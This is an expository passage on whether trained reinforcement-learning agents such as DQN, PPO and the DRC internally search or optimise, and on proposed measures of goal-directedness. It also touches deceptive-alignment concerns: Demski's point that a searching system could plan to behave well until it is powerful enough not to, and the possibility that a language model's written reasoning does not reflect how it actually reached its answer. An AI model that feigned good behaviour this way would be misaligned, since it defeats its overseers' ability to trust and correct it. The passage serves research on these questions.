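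The planning probably doesn't depend on that difference. Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC successfully with A3C, an older actor-critic method. PPO also trains a network to earn more reward, so it could plausibly produce a similar mechanism in the DRC, but these studies did not test that.

The argument that DQN can learn to search is less direct. The return from pushing a box depends on whether the agent can still solve the level afterwards, so a network that plans could predict Q-values more accurately. Recurrent versions such as R2D2 also have the memory to continue a plan from one move to the next. But DQN learns from different targets and older data, so a solution that another training algorithm finds may be hard for DQN to reach.

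Whether an agent learns to search depends at least as much on the game and the network as on the algorithm. Guez and colleagues used the same kind of training for the DRC and the network without a grid, but only the DRC benefited from extra time. Planning is less useful in the Atari game Breakout than in Sokoban, because the ball's next bounce usually matters more than a sequence of 50 moves.

### What a network can compute in one pass

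The original DQN had no memory beyond its four input frames, so any search would have had to fit into a single forward pass. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

A network without memory may still plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also studied a ResNet, which has many layers but no memory. A probe on all its layers predicted future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium-difficulty levels. The network formed its plan mostly in the early and middle layers and had to rebuild it at each move, so the plan didn't improve from one move to the next. The ResNet solved about 59% of a separate set of medium-difficulty levels, compared with about 77% for the DRC, even though it had more than twice as many weights. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet.

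How much search fits into one pass depends on the method. With three actions there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, far too many for a small network to score separately. Extending a route square by square takes much less computation, because the number of steps grows with the length of the route rather than the number of possible routes. If each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares, a route of 20 squares takes about 20 layers to extend from one end, or about 10 from both ends at once.

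The 2013 DQN has only four layers, so it can compute only a very short chain of steps, though its filters cover larger areas than the DRC's. It could compare a few short possibilities in parallel, but a long search like the one found in Sokoban seems unlikely. Depth doesn't strictly limit which moves a network can choose, because a wide enough network could in principle store a good response to every screen. Such a network would resemble the noughts-and-crosses table more than the minimax program.

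### Learning within an episode

Memory also lets a policy learn while its weights stay frozen. Suppose each game has two levers. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better lever changes at random from game to game. A policy without memory can't use earlier payouts to choose a lever, so on average it wins half the time.

A policy with memory can keep a running score. It adds 1 when the left lever gives a reward or the right one doesn't, and subtracts 1 when the right lever gives a reward or the left one doesn't. A score above zero means the left lever is probably better. If the left lever gives a reward twice in a row, the probability that it is the better one is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Training only has to find weights that keep this score and act on it. In 2016, recurrent networks trained with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, showed this kind of learning.

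Everitt's remark that nothing searches once the weights are frozen may not hold for recurrent agents, because freezing the weights stops the training algorithm but not any learning that happens in the activations.

Such learning isn't necessarily a search, since the lever policy only adds, subtracts and checks whether the total is above zero. A network might learn a procedure closer to real optimisation. Taufeeque and colleagues cite work from 2023 arguing that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can minimise a regression error as they run by fitting a line to examples in their input. They accept this as a kind of mesa-optimisation but not an agentic one, since fitting a line doesn't involve acting to reach a goal.

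### Search in written reasoning

Language models can spread a search over many forward passes by writing it down. For example, a model asked to make 34 from the numbers 4, 6 and 7 might write that 6 × 7 − 4 is 38, which is too high, then that 4 × 7 + 6 is 34, and give the second as its answer. The text contains two candidates and checks each against the target. If those checks determine the answer, this is a search in the ordinary sense, and the model can often do better by writing for longer.

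Developers train some of these models with methods related to PPO. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, with GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped ratio but replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question. Bush and colleagues compare how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in its written reasoning with how the DRC revises its plans.

The comparison is loose, because part of the language model's search happens outside the network. Each pass produces probabilities for the next piece of text, ordinary code picks one, and the model reads the result on its next pass. DQN also relies on outside code, but a programmer wrote the step that compares its actions. The language model learned to propose and reject answers in training, and the programmer wrote only the loop that feeds the text back. Whether this counts as "internal" search depends on whether the text is part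 of the system. The target of 34 also comes from the user, so the objective lasts only as long as the task.

The written checks may not determine the answer either. A model could settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it. One test is to edit the text, for instance by changing "too high" to "correct" after the first attempt, and see whether the model then gives that attempt as its answer. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues cites research on how far language models rely on their written reasoning. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues still considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

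Closely related training algorithms can produce both a small Breakout policy that acts after one forward pass and a language model that writes out and rejects several attempts. Before reinforcement learning begins, the language model has been trained on a great deal of human text, including many examples of people trying an idea and giving it up, so reinforcement learning may strengthen a behaviour it already had. "PPO" describes how the weights changed, so to find out whether the resulting policy searches, one has to examine the network, its memory and any text it generates for its own use.

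## Definitions based on behaviour, control or earlier optimisation

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC in 2019, but researchers didn't trace how such a network builds its plans until 2025. Few trained agents have been studied that closely. Other definitions of optimisation require much less knowledge of a network's internals. They depend on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, how unlikely its results are, how it recovers when pushed off course, or whether it works out its answers now or learned them earlier.

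### The intentional stance

Dennett's view, which Everitt recommended in the 2019 exchange, is based on how an observer predicts what a system will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay on the central chapter of Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, describes three ways to do this. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

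Someone could use any of the three stances to predict what a DQN agent playing Breakout will do. Someone using the physical stance would have to follow the currents in the computer's chips. Someone using the design stance would run the network on the current screen and look for the highest Q-value. Someone using the intentional stance would assume that the agent wants points and can see the ball falling to its left, and so predict that it will go left.

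For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, and there is no further question about whether it really has them. Everitt's tree counts because someone who assumes that it seeks sunlight can predict that its branches will grow towards a gap in the canopy. The prediction is equally good even if evolution did all the computing, by eliminating trees that grew the wrong way.

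Frozen DQN and PPO policies resemble the tree because training did most of the computing beforehand. Each counts as having a goal to the extent that we can predict its play by assuming it wants points. A PPO agent that plays well is therefore a better candidate for having a goal than a DQN agent that plays badly, regardless of what their outputs represent.

Someone applying the search criterion looks for a stored objective before deciding whether the system has a goal. Dennett reverses this usual order by first asking whether the intentional stance works. If it does, he is willing to interpret the internal states that regulate the behaviour as representations. Both Q-values and the activations of a PPO network could qualify. He also warns against confusing the claim that there is a real pattern in the behaviour with the claim that a similar pattern inside the system produces it. The second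 could be false even if the first is true.

The stance is more useful to some observers than to others. Dennett imagines Martians intelligent enough to predict human society particle by particle, who therefore don't need to think of people as wanting anything. A programmer with a copy of a frozen DQN is a little like these Martians, because she can run the network to find its next move. But to predict this way that most of the bricks will be gone in five minutes, she would also have to simulate the game and hundreds of further moves. She can make the same prediction at once by assuming that the agent wants points.

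In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that calling a system an agent because a goal predicts its behaviour isn't enough for arguments about AI risk. Those arguments are meant to explain why a system would do something new and harmful after deployment, and the usual explanation is that it is an agent with the wrong goal. Under this definition, we still need to know why the goal predicts the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar criticism of attempts to formalise the idea. Fitting a mathematical model of an agent to a system's behaviour shows only that the model fits. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

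Someone who likes Dennett's definition can accept the objection and leave it to research on mechanisms to explain the predictable behaviour. Dennett himself expects the predictions to fail in some conditions, just as knowing a computer's design doesn't tell anyone what it will do in liquid helium. But this reply gives up part of what Everitt wanted. He had suggested that a behavioural description of DQN might stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions, and the intentional stance gives no reason to expect that.

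### Optimisation power

A definition based on behaviour can also be a matter of degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits. His measure needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one and divides by the total. The power, in bits, is

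log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

If the outcome is in the best 1 in 1,024, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least that good, so the power is 2 bits.

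When outcomes aren't equally likely, the share is replaced by the probability of getting a result at least this good without optimisation. Suppose an unoptimised player picks each action with equal probability in the Breakout state where going left eventually scores and the other two actions lose the ball. It goes left one time in three, so going left counts as about 1.58 bits of optimisation. The other actions count as zero bits, because every outcome is at least as good as losing the ball. A DQN agent that goes left exerts about 1.58 bits. A PPO agent that goes left with probability 0.9 exerts about 1.43 bits on average, or 1.58 if it always takes its most probable action.

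By this measure, both frozen agents optimise, and the small difference between them comes from random sampling. A noughts-and-crosses table would score the same as the minimax program that filled it in. Yudkowsky does recognise that people give credit differently depending on where they think the work was done. He notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote the program once, but the program had to optimise each game separately.

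He also limits when it is useful to call something an optimiser. Including the system's goal and how powerful it is must make the whole account of what happens shorter than it would be without them. There must also be no better explanation. If we already know that a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to. The description is most useful when we can't predict a system's individual steps but can predict where it will end up, which is often the case with a good game-playing agent.

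The difficulty is choosing the unoptimised baseline. Suppose a player who moves at random reaches a trained agent's Breakout score in 1 game in 1,024, and a beginner reaches it in 1 game in 4. The same score then gives 10 bits of optimisation power measured against the random player and 2 bits measured against the beginner. If the baseline is a paddle that never moves, the score might have a probability of zero, and the formula would give infinite power.

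In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that a baseline of this kind makes a system look less optimised the more someone knows about how it works. Another replied that Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimisation is happening but doesn't define optimisation. The number represents how surprising the outcome would be to an observer if there were no optimiser, so it has to depend on what the observer expects. This defence is reasonable, but it means two people can measure the same frozen DQN, get different numbers and both be right.

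The defence didn't satisfy a third commenter, who imagined one button that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores far more bits. A better baseline might help, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but it would have to reflect how hard the task is, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show. The commenter concluded that choosing the baseline is practically the whole problem.

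A surprising outcome isn't always evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a 10-bit outcome has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without an optimiser, but is still evidence against one if we know that any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits. Beating random play in Breakout by a few bits may therefore be weak evidence that an agent is a capable optimiser, if we would have expected such an optimiser to clear the screen.

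The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so finishing second of three scores the same number of bits whether second place is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to correct this by accounting for how much better each outcome is. But adding a terrible outcome that could never happen changed the answers its main attempt gave, and the review ends without a satisfactory measure.

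### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure is easiest to apply when someone can list the options, as with a program that tries many designs. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that such programs are one of two kinds of optimiser. In *selection*, a process tries options and gets feedback on how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. In *control*, a system follows a single path through the world. It gets partial feedback along the way, and each action can change which options it has next.

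Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and it can't fly several routes and keep the best. It might also use a simple model to track the target's position and steer by formulas instead of comparing possible routes, though Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work. Such a missile would have no goal under the search criterion, even though it steers towards a target represented in its model of the world.

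A thermostat is a simpler controller that measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but Demski points out that a more complicated controller, with many sensors and ways to make corrections, might not store its target in any one place. He compares plants to very complex thermostats. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selection, comparing many possible continuations.

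Demski published the essay two days after Hubinger and colleagues began their series, partly to object to their definition. He thought they had restricted optimisation to selection and explicitly ruled out control. He agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but thought the restriction also excluded much more powerful things, such as plants. In his view, systems start to seem like agents at some stage before they search. He didn't claim there was one correct definition, and recommended studying selection and control separately.

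Frozen DQN and PPO agents are both controllers while they play, because each gets only one attempt at the game and every move affects the next screen. The DQN agent also performs a small selection at each move. Its argmax fits an extreme case Demski describes, in which options are so easy to evaluate that a system can check them all and output the best. A PPO agent that samples its actions has no such step. Training is closer to selection, because a developer who only wants a good final agent doesn't care how many games the earlier versions lost.

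A controller that contains a search can be good at selection and bad at control, or vice versa. Demski judges the search by how well it finds high-value options according to the system's own model, and the controller by what happens in the real environment. DQN's argmax is a perfect selector because it always finds the action with the highest Q-value, but the agent can still be a poor controller if its Q-values are wrong, as they were in Asterix and Wizard of Wor.

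The distinction between selection and control resolves part of the disagreement between Everitt and Mikulik. Mikulik was describing selection when he called DQN's argmax "rudimentary optimisation". Everitt's claim that a trained DQN behaves as if it were maximising the score is about control, so both claims can be true of the same agent.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) restates the distinction using a rocket aimed at a target. The rocket repeatedly checks and corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A sampled PPO policy resembles this rocket, since it turns each screen into a move without estimating what the alternatives would earn. A DQN agent does make those estimates. Ngo proposes that intelligent agents may often be guided by a *goal-model*, a picture of how they want the world to be, instead of a function that scores every possible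 state. For example, an architect with a clear idea of a great cathedral can keep moving the design towards it, but might struggle to say how much worse each alternative would be.

Ngo thinks people need selection when they are far from a goal. A school student who wants to run a large company has to choose between plans, whereas a chief executive can mostly rely on control. But he suspects that control also determines what people select, because they choose plans that fit the kind of person they believe they are. A commenter disagreed with his examples, arguing that the student can live out only one career, so choosing it in advance is still control. In the commenter's view, a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for her coach and keeps the one the coach likes best is closer to selecting.

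That dispute shows how hard it is to separate selection from control, as Demski had already found. He concluded that perfect feedback doesn't define selection, since stochastic gradient descent gets noisy feedback and still seems like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also rejected the idea that selection is judged only by its end result and control by every step, because evolution selects organisms but runs continuously in the world. He suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), he still treats them as two variants of optimisation.

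Measuring a controller's power raises the baseline problem again. A missile takes only one path, so measuring how narrow a target it hit requires deciding which other paths it could have taken. The missile also might not store a measure of success, so someone may have to infer one.

Demski replies to the charge of vagueness by arguing that the difference still matters for safety. A system that searches could plan to behave well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. A controller that doesn't search could also be powerful and pursue the wrong thing, but without an explicit plan of that kind. He adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

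### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting conditions, the *basin of attraction*, towards a small set of target conditions, and keeps doing so when disturbed. For example, a missile blown off course steers back towards its target, which a thrown stone can't do. The system has to include both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.

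One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with a guess x and reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, so the program is still heading for 1.414. If someone changes the guess to −3, however, the program will head for −1.414 instead, because the basin of attraction for the positive root stops at zero.

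A ball rolling in a valley is also an optimising system, though a weak one. It will reach the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier could stop it. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle with a cap isn't one either, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

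Flint also counts a tree growing in a patch of soil. It tends towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it can recover from losing a branch or even its whole trunk. Like Dennett, he doesn't require the tree to search, but he gives evolution less credit. He argues that natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive this particular tree's growth. The same distinction applies to a frozen agent. Training explains why the weights have the values they do, but during a game the frozen network and its action rule bring the paddle back under the ball.

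Flint says that a face-recognition network isn't an optimising system, because it evaluates an image and stops. A frozen Breakout network considered alone seems much the same, whether DQN or PPO trained it. The answer can change if the system includes the game. Suppose the target is a screen with no bricks. If the agent tends to clear the screen from many positions, and still does so after someone moves the paddle, the agent and the game together form an optimising system. The random moves that Mnih and colleagues added when they tested their agents are small disturbances of this kind. The basin of attraction is limited here too, because the agent loses the ball if someone moves it below the paddle.

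The verdict is the same for DQN and PPO agents of equal skill, but Flint describes two other properties that are more informative about them. The first is *duality*, how clearly a system divides into a part that optimises and a part being optimised. The agent and Breakout divide easily in this way, unlike a tree. The second is *retargetability*, whether a tiny change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. For example, changing a few numbers in a robot's memory might make it move a vase to a different place. Getting a frozen DQN or PPO agent to clear only the bricks on the left would probably take more training, because neither has an obvious stored target to change. The tabular Q-agent that needed a separate edit for every state had the same problem.

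Flint would drop the word "optimiser" and ask only whether the whole system is optimising, so he doesn't answer whether the network itself is an optimiser. He writes that a person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part that optimises for money. This is a limitation for AI safety, because developers train a network in one environment and then use it in another, so they want to know what carries over in the network itself.

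There is a partial reply for systems that divide clearly into network and environment, as this one does. We can ask whether adding the network turns the environment into an optimising system, and how much disturbance the combined system can withstand. Breakout doesn't tend towards an empty screen without a competent player, but it may with a good DQN agent. However, we have to ask again for each new environment. It is also unclear how small the target set of states has to be, since a set that leaves out just one possible state is technically smaller than the whole.

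### Direct and amortised optimisation

Flint separates the process that produced a system from what the system does now, and Beren Millidge bases his classification on a similar distinction. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), he calls optimisation *direct* if a system works out the best response when it meets a situation, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. *Amortised* optimisation uses a mapping learned in advance, like the second robot network that Kalashnikov and colleagues describe. Millidge classes Q-learning and policy gradients as amortised. In his view, agents trained with these methods repeat and generalise behaviour that earned reward in the past, without optimising for reward when they act.

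Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues formalise the classification in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020). They treat choosing actions as inferring which actions an agent would probably have taken, given that it acted optimally. They assume the probability that a step was optimal rises exponentially with its reward. The best approximate answer then consists of the action probabilities that maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus, much as in soft Q-learning.

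There are two ways to find those probabilities:

- In *iterative* inference, the program optimises the probabilities separately for each situation.
- In *amortised* inference, training finds one set of network weights that does well on average over all the situations in the data, and the network then produces the probabilities directly.

An iterative method and a trained network can give different answers. Suppose the best force for a robot is 0.2 in one situation and 0.6 in another. An iterative method can find both. A network that can output only one number for both situations might settle on 0.4, which is best on average but wrong in each. A larger network could learn both answers, but might still be wrong in a situation that did not occur in training.

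The paper also separates methods that choose whole sequences of actions, or plans, from methods that choose one action at a time. The two distinctions give four groups:

| | Plans | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Planning algorithms | Control theory |
| Amortised | No established methods | Standard model-free reinforcement learning |

*Model-free* methods learn values or actions without learning to predict what the environment will do next, so DQN and PPO both belong in the bottom right. The empty group interested Millidge and colleagues because it might lead to new algorithms.

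Their derivation of Q-learning shows why DQN belongs there even though it uses Q-values. They define a Q-value as the logarithm of the probability of acting optimally from now on, given the current state and action. A program can calculate these values by working backwards from the end of the task, which is iterative, or it can train a network to output them, as DQN does, which is amortised. The planner and the Q-agent in the two-state task differed in the same way.

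The two agents amortise slightly different things, though. PPO's network has learned to output action probabilities, while DQN's has learned to output action values, which the agent must still compare at every move. The formal scheme counts both methods as amortised because they map states directly to the quantity of interest, whether that is an action or a Q-value. Most of DQN's computation is in this mapping, so it makes sense to group it with PPO. But the scheme doesn't refute the view that the final argmax makes an agent an optimiser.

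A more serious objection is that the learned mapping might itself contain a direct optimiser. Millidge suggests in a postscript that mesa-optimisers are direct optimisers that form inside amortised ones. For some problems, the best way to produce good answers may be to solve each problem as it comes. He thought direct optimisation was difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence, but he was uncertain and expected that new architectures could change this. Later findings about the DRC support his caution, because an actor-critic method, which the scheme would classify as amortised, trained a recurrent network that builds and compares routes while it plays.

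The classification therefore describes how the training algorithm is supposed to produce answers, but a network trained by it may work differently. For an ordinary DQN with four layers, "amortised" probably describes the trained network too. Many systems also combine amortisation with search. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searches over possible moves, using learned networks to suggest promising ones and estimate positions.

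### Whether the search criterion leaves out humans

Hubinger and colleagues used humans as their main example of mesa-optimisers. Barnett thought this example undermined their definition. Most of what people do, such as walking, looking for food, talking or working, doesn't seem to involve searching through options and scoring them with an explicit objective. If people are dangerous without being optimisers by this definition, a trained network could be too.

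One commenter replied that the attackers of 11 September 2001 must surely have searched through possible plans for one that served their aims. Barnett conceded that someone who lists the options and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count, and that terrorist organisations might deliberate in this way, but he was talking about more typical behaviour. The example still weakens his argument, because the most dangerous things people do may be the things they plan most carefully. Another commenter similarly thought, though he was uncertain, that all the AI models he was most worried about would search internally, at least to the extent that humans do.

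Barnett also distinguished two reasons for calling something an optimiser. We may know that it searches internally, or we may not know how it works but predict its behaviour best by assuming it has a goal. He suspected that humans look like optimisers mainly for the second reason, and that better descriptions would replace this one as neuroscience improved. He therefore proposed redefining mesa-optimisers in terms of the intentional stance, so that a network counts as a mesa-optimiser if it is useful to interpret it as pursuing a goal, whether or not it searches. Under this definition, a frozen DQN or PPO policy could qualify without anyone examining its layers.

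Mikulik didn't think this was quite right either. He replied that the nature of a goal isn't only a matter of interpretation, because neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain, and people experience their own motives directly. He wanted to keep the distinction between an agent's goals and the reward that selected it, which he said makes sense on almost any account of goals, including Dennett's. Shah agreed with Barnett that the original definition was too narrow, and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would meet it.

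Part of this dispute comes from assuming that humans optimise in only one way. According to Millidge, research in cognitive science suggests that people use both kinds of optimisation. They rely almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and they plan when a problem is new and they have the energy for it. Under the search criterion, a person is therefore a good example of an optimiser when comparing routes around a closed road, but a poor one when driving a familiar route home. An ordinary frozen DQN or PPO policy can't switch in this way, because it uses a single forward pass whether the screen is familiar or not.

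## Measuring the goal-directedness of a trained policy

Barnett wanted to call a network a mesa-optimiser whenever a goal usefully explains its behaviour, but he didn't say how useful the explanation has to be. Researchers have since proposed several ways to measure this. In most of them, they assume a goal, work out how a system with that goal would act, and check how well this predicts what the actual system does. They also need to compare the prediction with a baseline, such as a simple mechanical rule or a random guess, and the choice of baseline has a large effect on the result.

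### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether a goal or a mechanical rule better explains how a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an *agent*, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. If it is a *device*, it reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, for example by turning right whenever it meets a wall. The method calculates how probable the observed moves are under each description, averaging over the four goals for an agent and over all the rules a device could follow. It gives the two descriptions equal prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the triangle is an agent.

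When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there. Running in circles and following walls both counted as device behaviour. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, which one could otherwise describe as the goal of a triangle that follows them.

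The triangle could be an agent by this measure without doing any search. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The same reasoning supports treating a skilled DQN or PPO policy as an agent.

The conclusion depends on how much the observer penalises long descriptions. In the general version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its starting probability. Suppose that describing a frozen network as a device, by listing its weights, takes a million bits more than describing it as an agent, by stating its goal, but that the goal gives each move half the probability that the weights do. After a million moves the two descriptions are equally probable, and after that the device description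 is more probable. The observer could therefore classify a frozen Breakout network as an agent at first and as a device later, although the network has not changed.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which uses random choice as the rival hypothesis instead. In their simplest example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. We can express the hypothesis that it wants the cheese as a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it.

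The first step is to work out what behaviour this goal predicts. An agent can pursue a goal badly, so the predictions should include imperfect behaviour. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as random as possible. These are the *maximum-entropy policies* for the goal. For the mouse, they are the policies that go towards the cheese with some fixed probability, wherever the cheese is.

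In a multi-step task, each maximum-entropy policy applies a softmax to soft Q-values multiplied by a number β, which is the reciprocal of the temperature in entropy-regularised training. A policy with a high β nearly always takes the best action, one with a β of zero chooses uniformly at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose badly.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts the policy π we are measuring, and to compare its predictions with chance:

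MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/m) ) ]

Here π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for that β, a is the action that π takes in state s, and m is the number of actions available. The sum covers every decision in an episode, and E averages over the episodes that π produces. The term log π_β(a|s) measures predictive accuracy, which is zero if π_β assigns the action probability 1 and falls as that probability gets smaller. The term log(1/m) is the accuracy of predicting that all actions are equally likely.

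Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.9, so its average accuracy is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing has an accuracy of ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

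| Probability of going towards the cheese | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which always runs away from the cheese, scores as high as one that always gets it, because both are equally predictable from the goal. In the two-state task used earlier, an agent that takes the argmin of its Q-values would also score as high as one that takes the argmax. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random play, but leave this out of their definition for simplicity.

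Fitting β also makes MEG independent of the units of reward, because the best β halves when the utilities double. If β were fixed at 1, doubling both utilities would raise the cheese hypothesis's predicted probability that the mouse goes the right way from 88% to 98%. MEG does depend on the length of the task. Its maximum is ln m for each decision, so an agent that makes 1,000 decisions with four actions each could score up to about 1,386 nats. A higher total may therefore reflect a longer game, which offers more chances to collect evidence of a goal.

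### When mistakes have different costs

One value of β has to fit all of a policy's decisions. Suppose a policy faces two separate choices and takes the better of two actions 90% of the time in each. A mistake loses 1 point in the first choice and 20 in the second. A maximum-entropy policy makes the 20-point mistake much less often than the 1-point mistake, so no β gives a 10% error rate for both. The best-fitting β gives a total goal-directedness score of about 0.41, compared with 0.74 if both mistakes lost the same number of points.

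This puts a DQN agent that makes some random moves at a disadvantage, because it is as likely to make one when a mistake would lose the ball as when a mistake would be harmless.

Something similar probably happened in the first experiment of MacDermott and colleagues. The agent moves on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, between the start and the goal. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on the cliff, and loses 1 for every other step. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 nats with respect to this reward. When the parameter for the probability of a non-greedy step was 0.1, the policy scored only 2.4, and the score fell to nearly zero as the parameter rose to 0.9.

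In their second experiment, they extended the goal to two, three and then four squares and measured the best policy for each version. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They explain the overall fall by pointing out that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it.

### When nobody knows the goal

A trained policy may pursue something other than its training reward. To allow for this, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score across a class of utility functions. In the cliff experiments, the class was all functions that a small neural network could compute from the agent's position. They trained this network and β together to predict the policy as well as possible.

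Letting the utility vary often changed the score substantially. The policy with the parameter of 0.1 scored 26.1 this way, compared with 2.4 for the actual reward. When the goal covered four squares, the best policy scored 35.4 instead of 18.9. It always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the actual reward did.

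Allowing any utility function in the class should never lower the score, as long as the class includes one close to the true reward. With a single goal square, though, the average score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, presumably because the network had not found the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this method guarantees only a lower bound.

The class must not include functions of the policy's own actions, or every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, much like the bottle cap with its trivial objective. Even sensible classes leave some ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy affects one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. If points in Breakout depend only on which bricks break, a policy will seem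 at least as directed at breaking bricks as at scoring points, so we can't conclude from MEG that the agent is pursuing points.

Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment and may take too much computation in large environments such as Atari games. The score also covers only the states that a policy visits, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different states.

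### Comparing random goals with random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't try to find a policy's goal. They ask whether the policy looks like the result of optimising some goal or other. They generate policies in three ways:

- In *uniform policy sampling*, they choose an action at random for every state.
- In *uniform reward sampling*, they choose a random reward for every state or transition, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
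- In *uniform sparsity sampling*, they do the same but give only some states or transitions a meaningful reward.

The goal-directedness of a policy is then a *likelihood ratio*, such as

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

Suppose an agent lives in a world with two rooms, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room. There are four deterministic policies, and choosing actions at random gives each a probability of 1/4. Now suppose each room has a random reward for every step spent there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Each room is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the two policies that settle in one room each have a probability of 1/2 under random rewards, and a ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, or 2. The other two policies, always staying put and always switching rooms, are best only if the rewards are equal,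 which has probability zero, so their ratio is zero.

Larger worlds have too many policies to count this way. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the sampling methods. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, the ratio is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

The first test used 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies that kept more states within reach were more likely to be optimal for some reward. The method could detect little in worlds with less structure. In one such world, no optimal policy came up more than three times across 10,000 sampled reward functions, so the optimal policies looked much like random ones.

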